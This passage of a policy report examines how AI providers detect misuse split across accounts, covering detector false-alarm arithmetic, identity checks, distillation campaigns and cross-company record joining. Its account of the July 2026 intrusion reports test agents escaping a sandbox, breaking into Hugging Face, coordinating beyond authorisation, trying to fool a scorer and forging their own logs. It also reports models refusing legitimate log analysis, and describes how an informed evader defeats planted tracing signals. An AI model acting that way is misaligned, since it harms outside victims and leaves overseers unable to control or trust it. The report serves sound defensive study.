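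With 14 cases in a group, a single case changes the group's rate by about 7 percentage points. Azarafrooz used one family of models and first-draft prompts, and warns against reading the results as rates for real traffic.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the requests in an attack with innocent requests for the same functionality. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse, identified the 365 pieces of functionality these required, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. Five of the eight detectors they tested scored about 0.97 to 0.99 at recognising requests for this functionality among unrelated traffic. But all eight scored only 0.49 to 0.54 at distinguishing the attack requests from the matching innocent ones.

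At first, several detectors seemed almost perfect at this too. Sun and colleagues then found that every innocent request began with the same 162 characters, left over from how they had generated the requests, and that the detectors were using those characters to identify them. Without that opening, the scores fell to about chance. Any test in which researchers write the harmful and innocent cases by different methods could have a similar flaw.

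Detectors were allowed to block at most 1 percent of the matching innocent requests, and the best one that stayed within this limit stopped about 2 percent of the attacks in the main test. This result applies to attackers whose requests the provider can't connect to one another. It doesn't contradict Magnet, which starts with all of a user's sessions under one ID. Together, the two studies suggest that the evidence is in the combination of requests, and that individual requests may contain none.

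Combinations of requests can also be innocent. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied distillation campaigns, in which a group of accounts collects a model's answers to train a copy. The study planted simulated campaigns in real chat logs and looked for accounts whose questions were jointly unusual. Groups of ordinary users can also stand out this way, for example when hundreds of students get the same homework. A campaign is noticed only if it looks more unusual than the most unusual innocent group in the same week.

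Khilar also simulated customers who used 3 or 10 accounts just to test the model on a standard set of mathematics questions. They set off the alarm in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as a real attempt to copy the model. The two activities involve much the same questions and differ in what people do with the answers.

### A hundred offenders among a million users

Nobody knows how many users split harmful tasks, but suppose that 100 of a provider's million users do. With a recall of 75 percent, Magnet would catch 75 of them. It also raised six false alarms in 168 innocent cases, a false-positive rate of about 3.6 percent. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 35,700 of the other 999,900 users, so only one alarm in 477 would be right.

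Isak and Dressman do not make this calculation. It follows from their figures, if half the scenarios were attacks and if Magnet made mistakes about real customers as often as it did in the test. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of offenders among users, the share of alarms that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This gives Magnet's precision of 95.5 percent when *p* is one half, but 0.2 percent when *p* is 1 in 10,000. F1 also falls, from 84 percent to 0.4 percent, although the detector hasn't changed. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and report how many attacks a monitor catches when it may flag up to 10 percent of innocent conversations. Even that allowance is generous, since *TwinGate* (2026), which describes another detector for split requests, calls a rival with a false-positive rate above 10 percent practically unusable.

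The figure of 35,700 is uncertain because it is based on six cases. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for six in 168 is about 1.6 to 7.6 percent, or roughly 16,000 to 76,000 innocent users, and nearly all the alarms are false at either end of that range.

A second stage of review can improve this a great deal, depending on how well the reviewer handles the people who reach it. In the following calculation, the second stage keeps 80 percent of the offenders:

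| Review | Offenders flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet alone | 75 | 35,700 | 0.2 percent |
| Second stage wrongly keeps 2 percent of innocent users | 60 | 714 | 7.8 percent |
| Second stage wrongly keeps 20 percent of innocent users | 60 | 7,140 | 0.8 percent |

One reviewer could spend an hour on each of the 774 remaining cases in the middle row and finish in less than half a year. At the same pace, the 35,800 alarms from Magnet alone would take about 20 reviewers a year.

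The bottom row is probably closer to what a provider would get from a second model reading the same conversations. The innocent users who reach the second stage are those whose work already looked like an attack, and Azarafrooz's best detector flagged 21 percent of such cases. A reviewer who gets new information can do much better. In the invoice case, the provider could settle the matter in a few minutes by asking the real timber merchant whether it has changed banks, but the provider would have to disclose its suspicion to an outsider.

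Two-stage systems are at least practical to run. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, ran a lightweight monitor on all traffic and a more thorough one, which compares conversations from different accounts, on only about 1 percent of it. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of innocent conversations. With a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8 percent of attacks and interrupted 1.5 percent of innocent conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of interruptions caught 55 percent. The system's advantage narrowed as the traffic became more realistic, and even the hundred-to-one test was far from a ratio of ten thousand to one.

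Some detectors have much lower false-positive rates. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe that reads a model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse. The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56 percent), but a provider that acts against users needs to know the rate per user. If the mistakes were independent, someone with 100 sessions would have a 43 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same few people, such as security testers, and leave most customers unaffected. The probe also classifies each session separately, so its low rate doesn't show that anyone can detect split tasks with as few false alarms.

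### How often bank alarms are false

Most of the alerts banks review have been false alarms for decades. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of American banks, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4 percent of the reports led to further inquiries from law enforcement. If that figure held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 would have led to an inquiry.

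The institute represents banks, which would like lighter rules, but a paper published by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, gives similar figures. It estimates that 70 to 95 percent of alerts are false and 2 to 10 percent become reports, and adds that such data are hard to collect. These figures don't measure guilt, because an alert that a bank dismisses may have been about a launderer.

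These are shares of alarms, so the comparable figure for Magnet is 0.2 percent, not its false-positive rate of 3.6 percent. If every bank report counts as a correct alarm, Magnet's share of correct alarms would be about a twentieth of the banks'. To match the banks' 4 percent, a provider would need around 2,000 offenders per million users, or a detector that flagged only 0.18 percent of innocent users and still caught 75 of the 100 offenders. A second stage like the one in the middle row of the table would also be enough.

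Matching the banks would not satisfy the critics, who think the banks' own record is poor. But the comparison does suggest that a high proportion of false alarms doesn't by itself make monitoring unworkable. The harm each false alarm does matters more. An innocent customer loses some privacy if a reviewer reads their conversations and closes the file, but if the provider suspends accounts automatically, 35,700 people lose a service they may need for work.

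### Data that would settle the question

A provider could learn most of what is missing by running a detector on real accounts for several months without acting on the alarms. It would have to set the threshold beforehand and count false alarms per user. Investigators would then examine a random sample of the flagged accounts, using evidence from outside the logs where possible. They would need that evidence because someone who reads only the timber merchant's letter can't tell whether the account number is genuine.

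Results for each group would be more useful than an overall average. An average of 0.2 percent could include a rate of 20 percent among accountants or security testers. The provider could publish group results without releasing anyone's conversations.

The trial would have to be long. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 samples of ordinary traffic, but this shows only that its false alarm rate is probably below about 12 percent, because the samples came from only 24 weeks and samples from the same week resemble each other. If all 960 had been independent, the limit would have been about 0.3 percent. Traffic also changes over time. When Khilar set thresholds on early weeks so that 1 percent of ordinary weeks would trigger an alarm, 12 percent of later ordinary weeks did.

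Missed offenders are harder to count. In the example of a million users, Magnet misses 25 offenders among about 964,000 unflagged accounts, or about one in 38,600. A random check of a thousand unflagged accounts would almost certainly find none of them. The provider would do better to start with offenders others have identified, such as fraudsters traced by a bank or the police, and check whether the detector had flagged their accounts. This would still leave out offenders nobody has caught, who may be the ones who split their tasks most carefully.

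Bank regulators have not collected comparable data in more than fifty years of reporting. *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden*, in Money Laundering News, quotes FinCEN as saying it would need more information about different monitoring systems and how hard it is to determine whether alerts are "true alerts". AI providers could start sooner, since they already hold the conversations and can rerun a new detector on old ones. Supporters of monitoring would have a strong case if a trial found that a detector caught most of the known offenders and flagged no more than about 2 in 1,000 innocent users, including those whose work resembles an attack. A rate near Magnet's 3.6 percent would support the critics, unless the provider had a second stage that could clear most of the innocent users it flagged without harming them.

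## Does a verified account reveal who is behind it?

Magnet can miss attackers who spread their work over several accounts, a problem that Isak and Dressman leave to future research. Identity checks could help by showing the provider when two accounts have the same owner. But the provider may not do the check, or may properly verify someone other than the person who uses the account. There is evidence from finance on both problems.

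### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. International rules require that the authorities be able to find its beneficial owner. In practice this depends on the firms that form companies for clients, and in many countries nobody licenses those firms. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested them by posing as customers. Around 2011 their team sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that they had found through Google searches in 182 countries. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other developed countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries.

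The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. In nearly all the emails, the consultant asked which identity documents the firm required. The researchers assigned the other details at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country that people associate with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, he cited the FATF rule on identification, mentioned penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

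Two people scored each reply separately. A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID, and partly if it asked for weaker proof. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for any documents. The remaining firms refused or didn't answer. Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all. The following results are for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms:

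| Version of the email | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 percent | 18.9 percent | 44.9 percent |
| Cites the FATF rule | 9.0 percent | 16.9 percent | 48.6 percent |
| Cites the rule and penalties | 7.6 percent | 15.9 percent | 49.6 percent |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0 percent | 14.2 percent | 49.9 percent |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9 percent | 15.2 percent | 53.6 percent |
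| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4 percent | 15.3 percent | 58.1 percent |

The customer with signs of corruption could get an anonymous company as easily as the Norwegian, though FATF tells firms to examine such customers more closely. The customer with signs of terrorist financing got fewer offers, largely because fewer firms replied. Reminding firms of the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it probably wasn't the problem. Mentioning the tax authority to American firms cut anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

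The team also calculated that, to get an anonymous company, a customer would have to approach an average of about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or 8 in developed countries. A later paper from the project puts the figure for developed countries at around 10. In the separate American sample of 1,722 firms, only ten replies asked for certified documents, and 41.5 percent asked for no documents. Specialist incorporation services were much more willing to sell than law firms, which seldom answered. These counts treat silence as compliance, which is generous, because more than nine in ten of the silent firms also ignored a harmless question about whether they were still in business.

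The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). Ten percent led to an offer without ID, up from 8.7 percent, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The team calls the comparison tentative because the two lists of firms differed, but it shows no sign of improvement over a decade in which governments tightened the rules. Several governments had introduced public registers of beneficial owners without requiring proof, and the British register came to list a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven".

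Checks can work where somebody enforces them. In eight of the places that received at least 25 emails, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, no firm offered anonymity. But customers can choose where to buy, and sending a dozen emails takes little effort. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so they didn't learn whether a strict firm would notice a forged passport, or a genuine one lent for a fee.

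### The right name and the wrong person

A bank can correctly verify a money mule's identity and still not know who controls the account. RUSI's *Following the Fraud* explains that in frauds that trick people into making a payment, the mule often operates the receiving account, but the fraudster controls it.

British banks and other firms filed more than 13,000 money-mule cases with Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, in the first half of 2026, 69 percent more than a year earlier (Cifas, *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*). Some of the rise comes from better detection and a new filing category (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*). In a 2023 operation with Europol, police forces from 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and arrested 1,013 people (European Banking Federation, *Paper trail ends in jail time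 for 1013 money mules*).

None of these totals shows how many mules knew what they were doing. A study for Britain's Home Office, *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), uses the FBI's three categories and adds a fourth, "unknowing" mules. Criminals use these people's accounts without their knowledge, for example after stealing their identities. Cifas counts mule cases as misuse by the genuine account holder, so its figure probably leaves out most of this group.

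Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed 99 people who had moved money for others. In 80 percent of the 251 activities they described, the request came from someone they knew, online or in person. The researchers also interviewed nine mules at length, and all nine had been unwitting. That can't be taken as typical, because people who knowingly committed a crime have good reason not to volunteer. But ignorance seems common. In a 2024 poll, 37 percent of British respondents thought it illegal for a woman to give an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 and commission, and 36 percent thought it legal. Others may know it is illegal and not much mind. In Cifas surveys, the share of adults who call money muling "reasonable" rose from 5 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025.

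AI account holders can become involved in similar ways. A customer can sell access knowingly, lend an account to a friend without asking why, or have a key stolen. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to reach its OpenAI service and selling the access to others. The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion also involved exposed credentials. When a key is stolen, investigators who trace the account to a verified name find another victim.

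### Twenty-four thousand accounts

The largest documented networks of false AI accounts belong to distillation campaigns, which aim to copy a model from its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so the volume looked strange only when Anthropic considered the accounts together.

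Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, according to Anthropic. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Several kinds of evidence connected the accounts, and none of it included the names on them. The accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. Anthropic then used technical data attached to the requests to trace some of these accounts to individual researchers. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with that company's published product plans. Other firms had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

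Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud firms and the authorities. It also began working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training, and tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published its conclusions but not the underlying records. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in a joint advisory on distillation, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", intermediaries that automatically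 obscure data about the user, and premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among developers.

The advisory says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. This discrepancy makes the advisory less reliable on which models were trained on which others' outputs, though it hardly affects the evidence that resellers exist.

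The three agencies recommend watching for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately or use far more than expected for their subscription. They also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers of model access to compare records, because the campaigns spread requests over many services to avoid detection at any one.

### How weak signals join accounts, and when they mislead

When names can't be trusted, a provider can look for details that accounts have in common. A shared payment card is usually a strong sign of a link, because strangers seldom use the same one. Device details such as software version, language and screen size are weaker evidence, since the same combination may fit thousands of other machines. A network address can belong to one home or to everybody in a large building. Timing is informative if, for example, one account regularly goes inactive just before another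 becomes active.

Suppose the fraudster in the invoice case uses three accounts at the AI provider:

| Account | Request | Network address | Device description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Profile of the furniture maker | Same as account 2 | Unlike the others |
| 2 | Invoice in the timber merchant's name | Same as account 1 | Same as account 3 |
| 3 | Letter about new bank details | Unlike the others | Same as account 2 |

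Accounts 1 and 3 have nothing in common, but account 2 connects them. Suppose the provider has found that accounts with matching addresses have the same user 60 percent of the time, and accounts with matching devices 70 percent of the time. If the two signals go wrong independently, the chance that one person uses all three accounts is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent. So one person probably doesn't use all three, even though each link is probably correct. A provider that merged linked accounts would overlook this, and the risk of error would grow with every account it added to the chain.

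Further evidence can strengthen the inference. Suppose the provider notices that the three accounts are always active one after another, a pattern ten times as common when one person runs all three. The odds that one person runs them rise from 42:58 to 420:58, a probability of about 88 percent. That would justify a closer look, though probably not a ban.

Now suppose the three accounts belong to colleagues at an accounting firm. They share a network address because they share an office, their devices match because the firm bought identical laptops, and they are active at similar times because they keep the same hours. The firm may also pay for all the accounts with one card. These signals all have the same innocent cause, so the provider can't treat them as independent evidence that one person runs all three accounts. If 200 employees each have an account, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900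 pairs of accounts with a matching address, and no pair belongs to a single person.

Merging these accounts would also cause false alarms in any detector that uses them. Suppose one accountant researches a client's suppliers, a second prepares invoices and a third writes to customers about new bank details. In Magnet's terms, the merged "user" would have all three capabilities and be flagged, although none of the accountants had done anything unusual. To avoid this, the provider could give less weight to signals that many accounts share, while still giving heavy weight to the fraudster's bank account number.

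A reseller causes a different kind of error. Its accounts are under common control, so the provider is right to link them, but the reseller's customers are unrelated. The supplier profile might be for the fraudster and the invoice for an honest merchant who wanted cheap access. The payment card and the network address both lead to the reseller. Only the reseller's records, if it keeps any, could show which customer sent which request. Banning all the reseller's accounts would cut off the honest merchant along with the fraudster, and either could move to another reseller.

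### Models that need no account

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no account for a provider to verify or link. If they rent a server, the cloud company has a customer's name and a record of computing time, but normally no reason to look at the requests sent to the model. Identity checks at AI providers therefore matter mainly for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do.

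As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. That estimate was for general ability, and the lag may differ for a particular kind of crime.

The gap between hosted and open-weight models doesn't help against the invoice fraud, because open-weight models can already write a convincing business letter. It helps more against a difficult intrusion. If only hosted models can find a certain kind of software flaw, the software's maintainers can use them to find and repair it before everyone can run an equally capable model privately. A few months is enough time for a company that updates its systems promptly, but not for a hospital that updates them once a year.

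The range of tasks that require a hosted model may also be narrow. In the test by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, only about 1 percent of the candidate questions qualified as worth splitting. An offender can further limit what needs a hosted model by doing the revealing parts of a task privately and sending out only the hard part, which may look harmless by itself.

Distillation through the fraudulent accounts also helps other developers close the gap. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a large amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a provider fails to link such accounts, its other checks may therefore stop being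 useful sooner.

### What the checks are still worth

Identity checks make anonymity harder and more expensive to get, at least for some people. A customer in the shell-company experiment had to approach about three times as many firms in tax havens as in developed countries. With AI, an offender who can't pass a check has to find a reseller, pay it and replace accounts as providers ban them. How much this adds to the price is unclear. It may add little for a large buyer, since the three agencies say the distillers saved money by sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

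Identity checks probably work better against casual offenders than well-organised ones. People as careless as some of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs are likely to give up when asked for a passport, or to hand over their own. Checks are least likely to stop people with the patience and money to organise many accounts, who are also the most likely to split a task well.

The name on a verified account can help investigators even when it belongs to the wrong person. A money mule can describe who made the request, how they got in touch and where the money went next. The 2023 police operation identified one recruiter for every 23 mules, which shows that investigators sometimes find the people behind the account holders. The ratio doesn't show how often a mule leads to a recruiter, because one recruiter can manage many mules. Similarly, the holder of a lent AI account may know who borrowed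 it, and a reseller may have payment records.

In the invoice case, the police would do best to start with the bank account that received the money. If its holder is a mule who answered a job advertisement, the messages from the supposed employer may contain a phone number or an email address. The police can take these details to the mail service and the AI provider. The AI provider could then search for accounts with the same details, including any the fraudster opened in other people's names.

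## Can records held by different companies be joined?

When the police take a phone number from a money mule to the mail service, and from there to the AI provider, they are joining records by hand. This works only if each company has kept its records, its files share some detail with the next company's, and somebody thinks to ask. Identity checks, monitoring and event graphs all depend on this kind of join when a task crosses companies. The best-documented example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which two companies at first investigated separately.

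### One intrusion, two investigations

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and was relying on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents began reaching the internet on 8 July through a service meant only to supply software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold material about the test, and compromised part of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

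The agents worked largely through other people's systems. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and stored files in someone's account at a company the report calls Organization 1. They also sent some requests through a public screenshot service. The owners of these systems were unwitting intermediaries, and each could have seen only a small part of the activity.

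On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion. The company did not know which model was behind it, or even whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (A timeline by Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July.)

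On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI staff traced some of the activity to the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials among that account's files. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

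Three records connected the investigations:

| Record | What OpenAI had | What Hugging Face had |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Copies in the Organization 1 account | Two that it had already replaced after the break-in |
| The Organization 1 account | Evidence that the agents stored files there | The same account in its own investigation |
| The name of OpenAI's package server | The server that the agents had used to reach the internet | The same name in its own investigation |

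A credential is very good evidence for joining two companies' records because it is a long random string, which both are very unlikely to have by chance. The companies can also compare it without sharing the rest of their logs. The server name is weaker evidence because an intruder may route traffic through a victim's machine, as these agents did with the Modal customer's application. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the name.

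The companies made the connection almost by accident, since OpenAI had called to protect Hugging Face's credentials. Conditions were also unusually favourable because OpenAI was both the provider and the principal, so it didn't have to work out who was behind a customer account, and it was willing to admit its part. Even so, it missed earlier signs. On 27 June its staff had linked suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package server, and two days later they restarted their cyber tests with new restrictions.

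### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's logs covered only what happened on its systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The evidence for the first two days was outside Hugging Face's systems.

While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs that the agents had left in a Modal customer's application. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains how investigators reconstructed the events, in a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators extracted the agents' actions from the logs, matched them to commands and test submissions, and compared them with Hugging Face's own records of the same events. This gave about 17,600 actions,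 which they grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions and split them into pieces, but the investigators deciphered most of them.

Hugging Face used an AI model for much of this work, but it could not use one of the leading hosted models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Anthropic's models refused much of the task because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which is useful for anyone who has to analyse another firm's records.

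Without the recovered logs, which a more careful intruder would have deleted, Hugging Face would have known much less about how the agents reached it.

### What the agents' own transcripts added

OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices reading the other half of the evidence. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

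METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. No person had authorised this delegation chain, and the identity fields in current agent protocols would not have recorded it.

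These agents took part knowingly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, which had records of the agents' actions, believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions. The METR and Redwood researchers could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had decided that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. Investigators may need both the victim's and the provider's records to establish what an agent did and why.

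The provider's records may be wrong, however. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, agents made the log show one command while a different one ran. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out larger ones. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI models that were often unreliable. A victim's logs can expose such forgery, which is one reason HANSARD requires independent witnesses in separately controlled systems before anyone names a principal.

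The researchers' remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact their report, so the account of who noticed what and when comes mainly from OpenAI. Nobody disputes where the attack came from, but accountability is less settled. In August, Schneier asked why the United States wasn't prosecuting OpenAI under its computer-crime law.

### A false tip that went unnoticed

Records held in two places can also go unconnected for months because nobody compares them. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder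 website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged the practical effects of this and similar incidents to be minimal. The police had marked the tip as spam, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. They had the tip's text and arrival time, which would have made the session easy to find, but they had no reason to connect the tip to Anthropic.

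Without a lead from the victim, a provider has to search all its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of that size for test runs in which models had mistakenly been given access to the open internet. If the victim could supply a distinctive phrase and a time, the provider would have far less to read.

### Planting a signal for the provider to find

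Chocron and colleagues propose creating that lead on purpose, to find the account behind an agent. Their protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, lists properties that could plausibly appear in whatever the agent reads. It secretly picks a few at random and works them into a message, web page or file that the agent is likely to read.
2. It notes when the agent reads the material, then sends the chosen properties and a short time window to each participating provider.
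3. Each provider checks the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the chosen properties appear in each.
4. Sessions with enough of them go on a ranked list of candidates. The provider can investigate these accounts itself, or pass the list back for legal follow-up. The authorised party never sees the other sessions.

The simplest signal is an invented reference number. When the operator isn't trying to hide, the provider only has to search for that number, and in the experiments this search found every number that reached the model. But an operator can remove the number by putting a program between the agent and the outside world that rewrites all incoming text.

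For such operators, the researchers use properties of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the way a page is organised. Many innocent sessions will have one of these properties, so the evidence comes from several appearing together. The list for conversations has 30 properties, and the authorised party can choose five of them in 142,506 ways. Even an operator that knows the whole list may not know which five to remove.

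The researchers tested this on simulated conversations, on web pages and on agents solving hacking exercises. With five planted properties, the results were as follows:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after informed evasion | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9 percent | 96.2 percent | 93.9 percent | 10.6 percent |
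| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4 percent | 83.1 percent | 19.2 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4 percent | 92.9 percent | 71.4 percent | 3.6 percent |

The informed evader knows the full list and rewrites every property on it that it can find. This works less well on web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, so the evader tends to miss something. A short message may show a property only once, which leaves less for the evader to miss.

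Evasion makes the agent less effective because it alters information the agent needs. In a test with nine planted properties per conversation, the rewriting made messages more than twice as long and lost 28 percent of the names and 27 percent of the numbers, and the provider still found 84.7 percent of the sessions. Losing that many numbers from customers' replies would be a serious problem for an invoice fraudster. In a hacking test with six properties, the rewriting cut the share of exercises the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent.

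The figures for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to analyze, and nobody compared examples of equal length. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

Even a low rate of false matches can leave many innocent candidates. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active in the time window and one belongs to the fraudster's agent. A rate of 1.5 percent gives about 150 innocent candidates. A stricter rule of six matches out of nine lowers Chocron and colleagues' rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 innocent candidates, but the provider then finds only 79 percent of the marked sessions. The authorised party could instead plant two sets of five at different times. If the same 10,000 accounts were active both times and the errors were independent, only two or three innocent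 accounts would match twice, and the provider would still find the right one 93 percent of the time. However, the errors probably wouldn't be fully independent.

In the invoice case, the police could answer the fraudulent letter in the furniture maker's name and put the signal in the reply. The mail agent would read it, and its provider could find the account. But the method works only on an agent that is still reading when the signal is sent. The research and drafting sessions finished before the letter arrived, so the signal wouldn't appear in them unless the fraudster pasted the reply into the same AI account to draft an answer. The provider must also search the right logs. If Hugging Face had planted a signal during the intrusion, OpenAI would have found it only by searching its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. Like identity checks, the method doesn't work on an open-weight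 model running on the operator's own computer.

### What banks learned from pooling data

Banks have tried to join records before anyone reports a crime. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has run two large experiments on this, both with artificial data.

Project Aurora, published in 2023, simulated payments among banks in several countries and hid laundering networks in them. The team compared detection using each bank's own data, national data, and data from several countries. Network analysis of pooled payment data found up to three times as many complex schemes as banks working alone with conventional rules, with up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. These best-case figures combine the effects of pooling data and changing the method, so a bank that switched to network analysis without sharing data would presumably have got part of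 the improvement.

Project Hertha, run with the Bank of England and published in 2025, measured how much an electronic payment system could add to its member banks' own checks. The system has records of payments among all the banks but little information about the customers. In a simulation with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, banks that used the system's findings identified 12 percent more illicit accounts than they would have otherwise. For patterns of crime they had not seen before, the improvement was 26 percent.

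Hertha is probably the better guide to what AI companies could expect, because they are more likely to share a few details about each account than whole conversations. If companies working alone found 100 accounts involved in split tasks, a gain of Hertha's size would raise that to 112. Even that gain may be optimistic, since a payment has the same amount and date at both banks, while two pieces of a split task may have no words in common.

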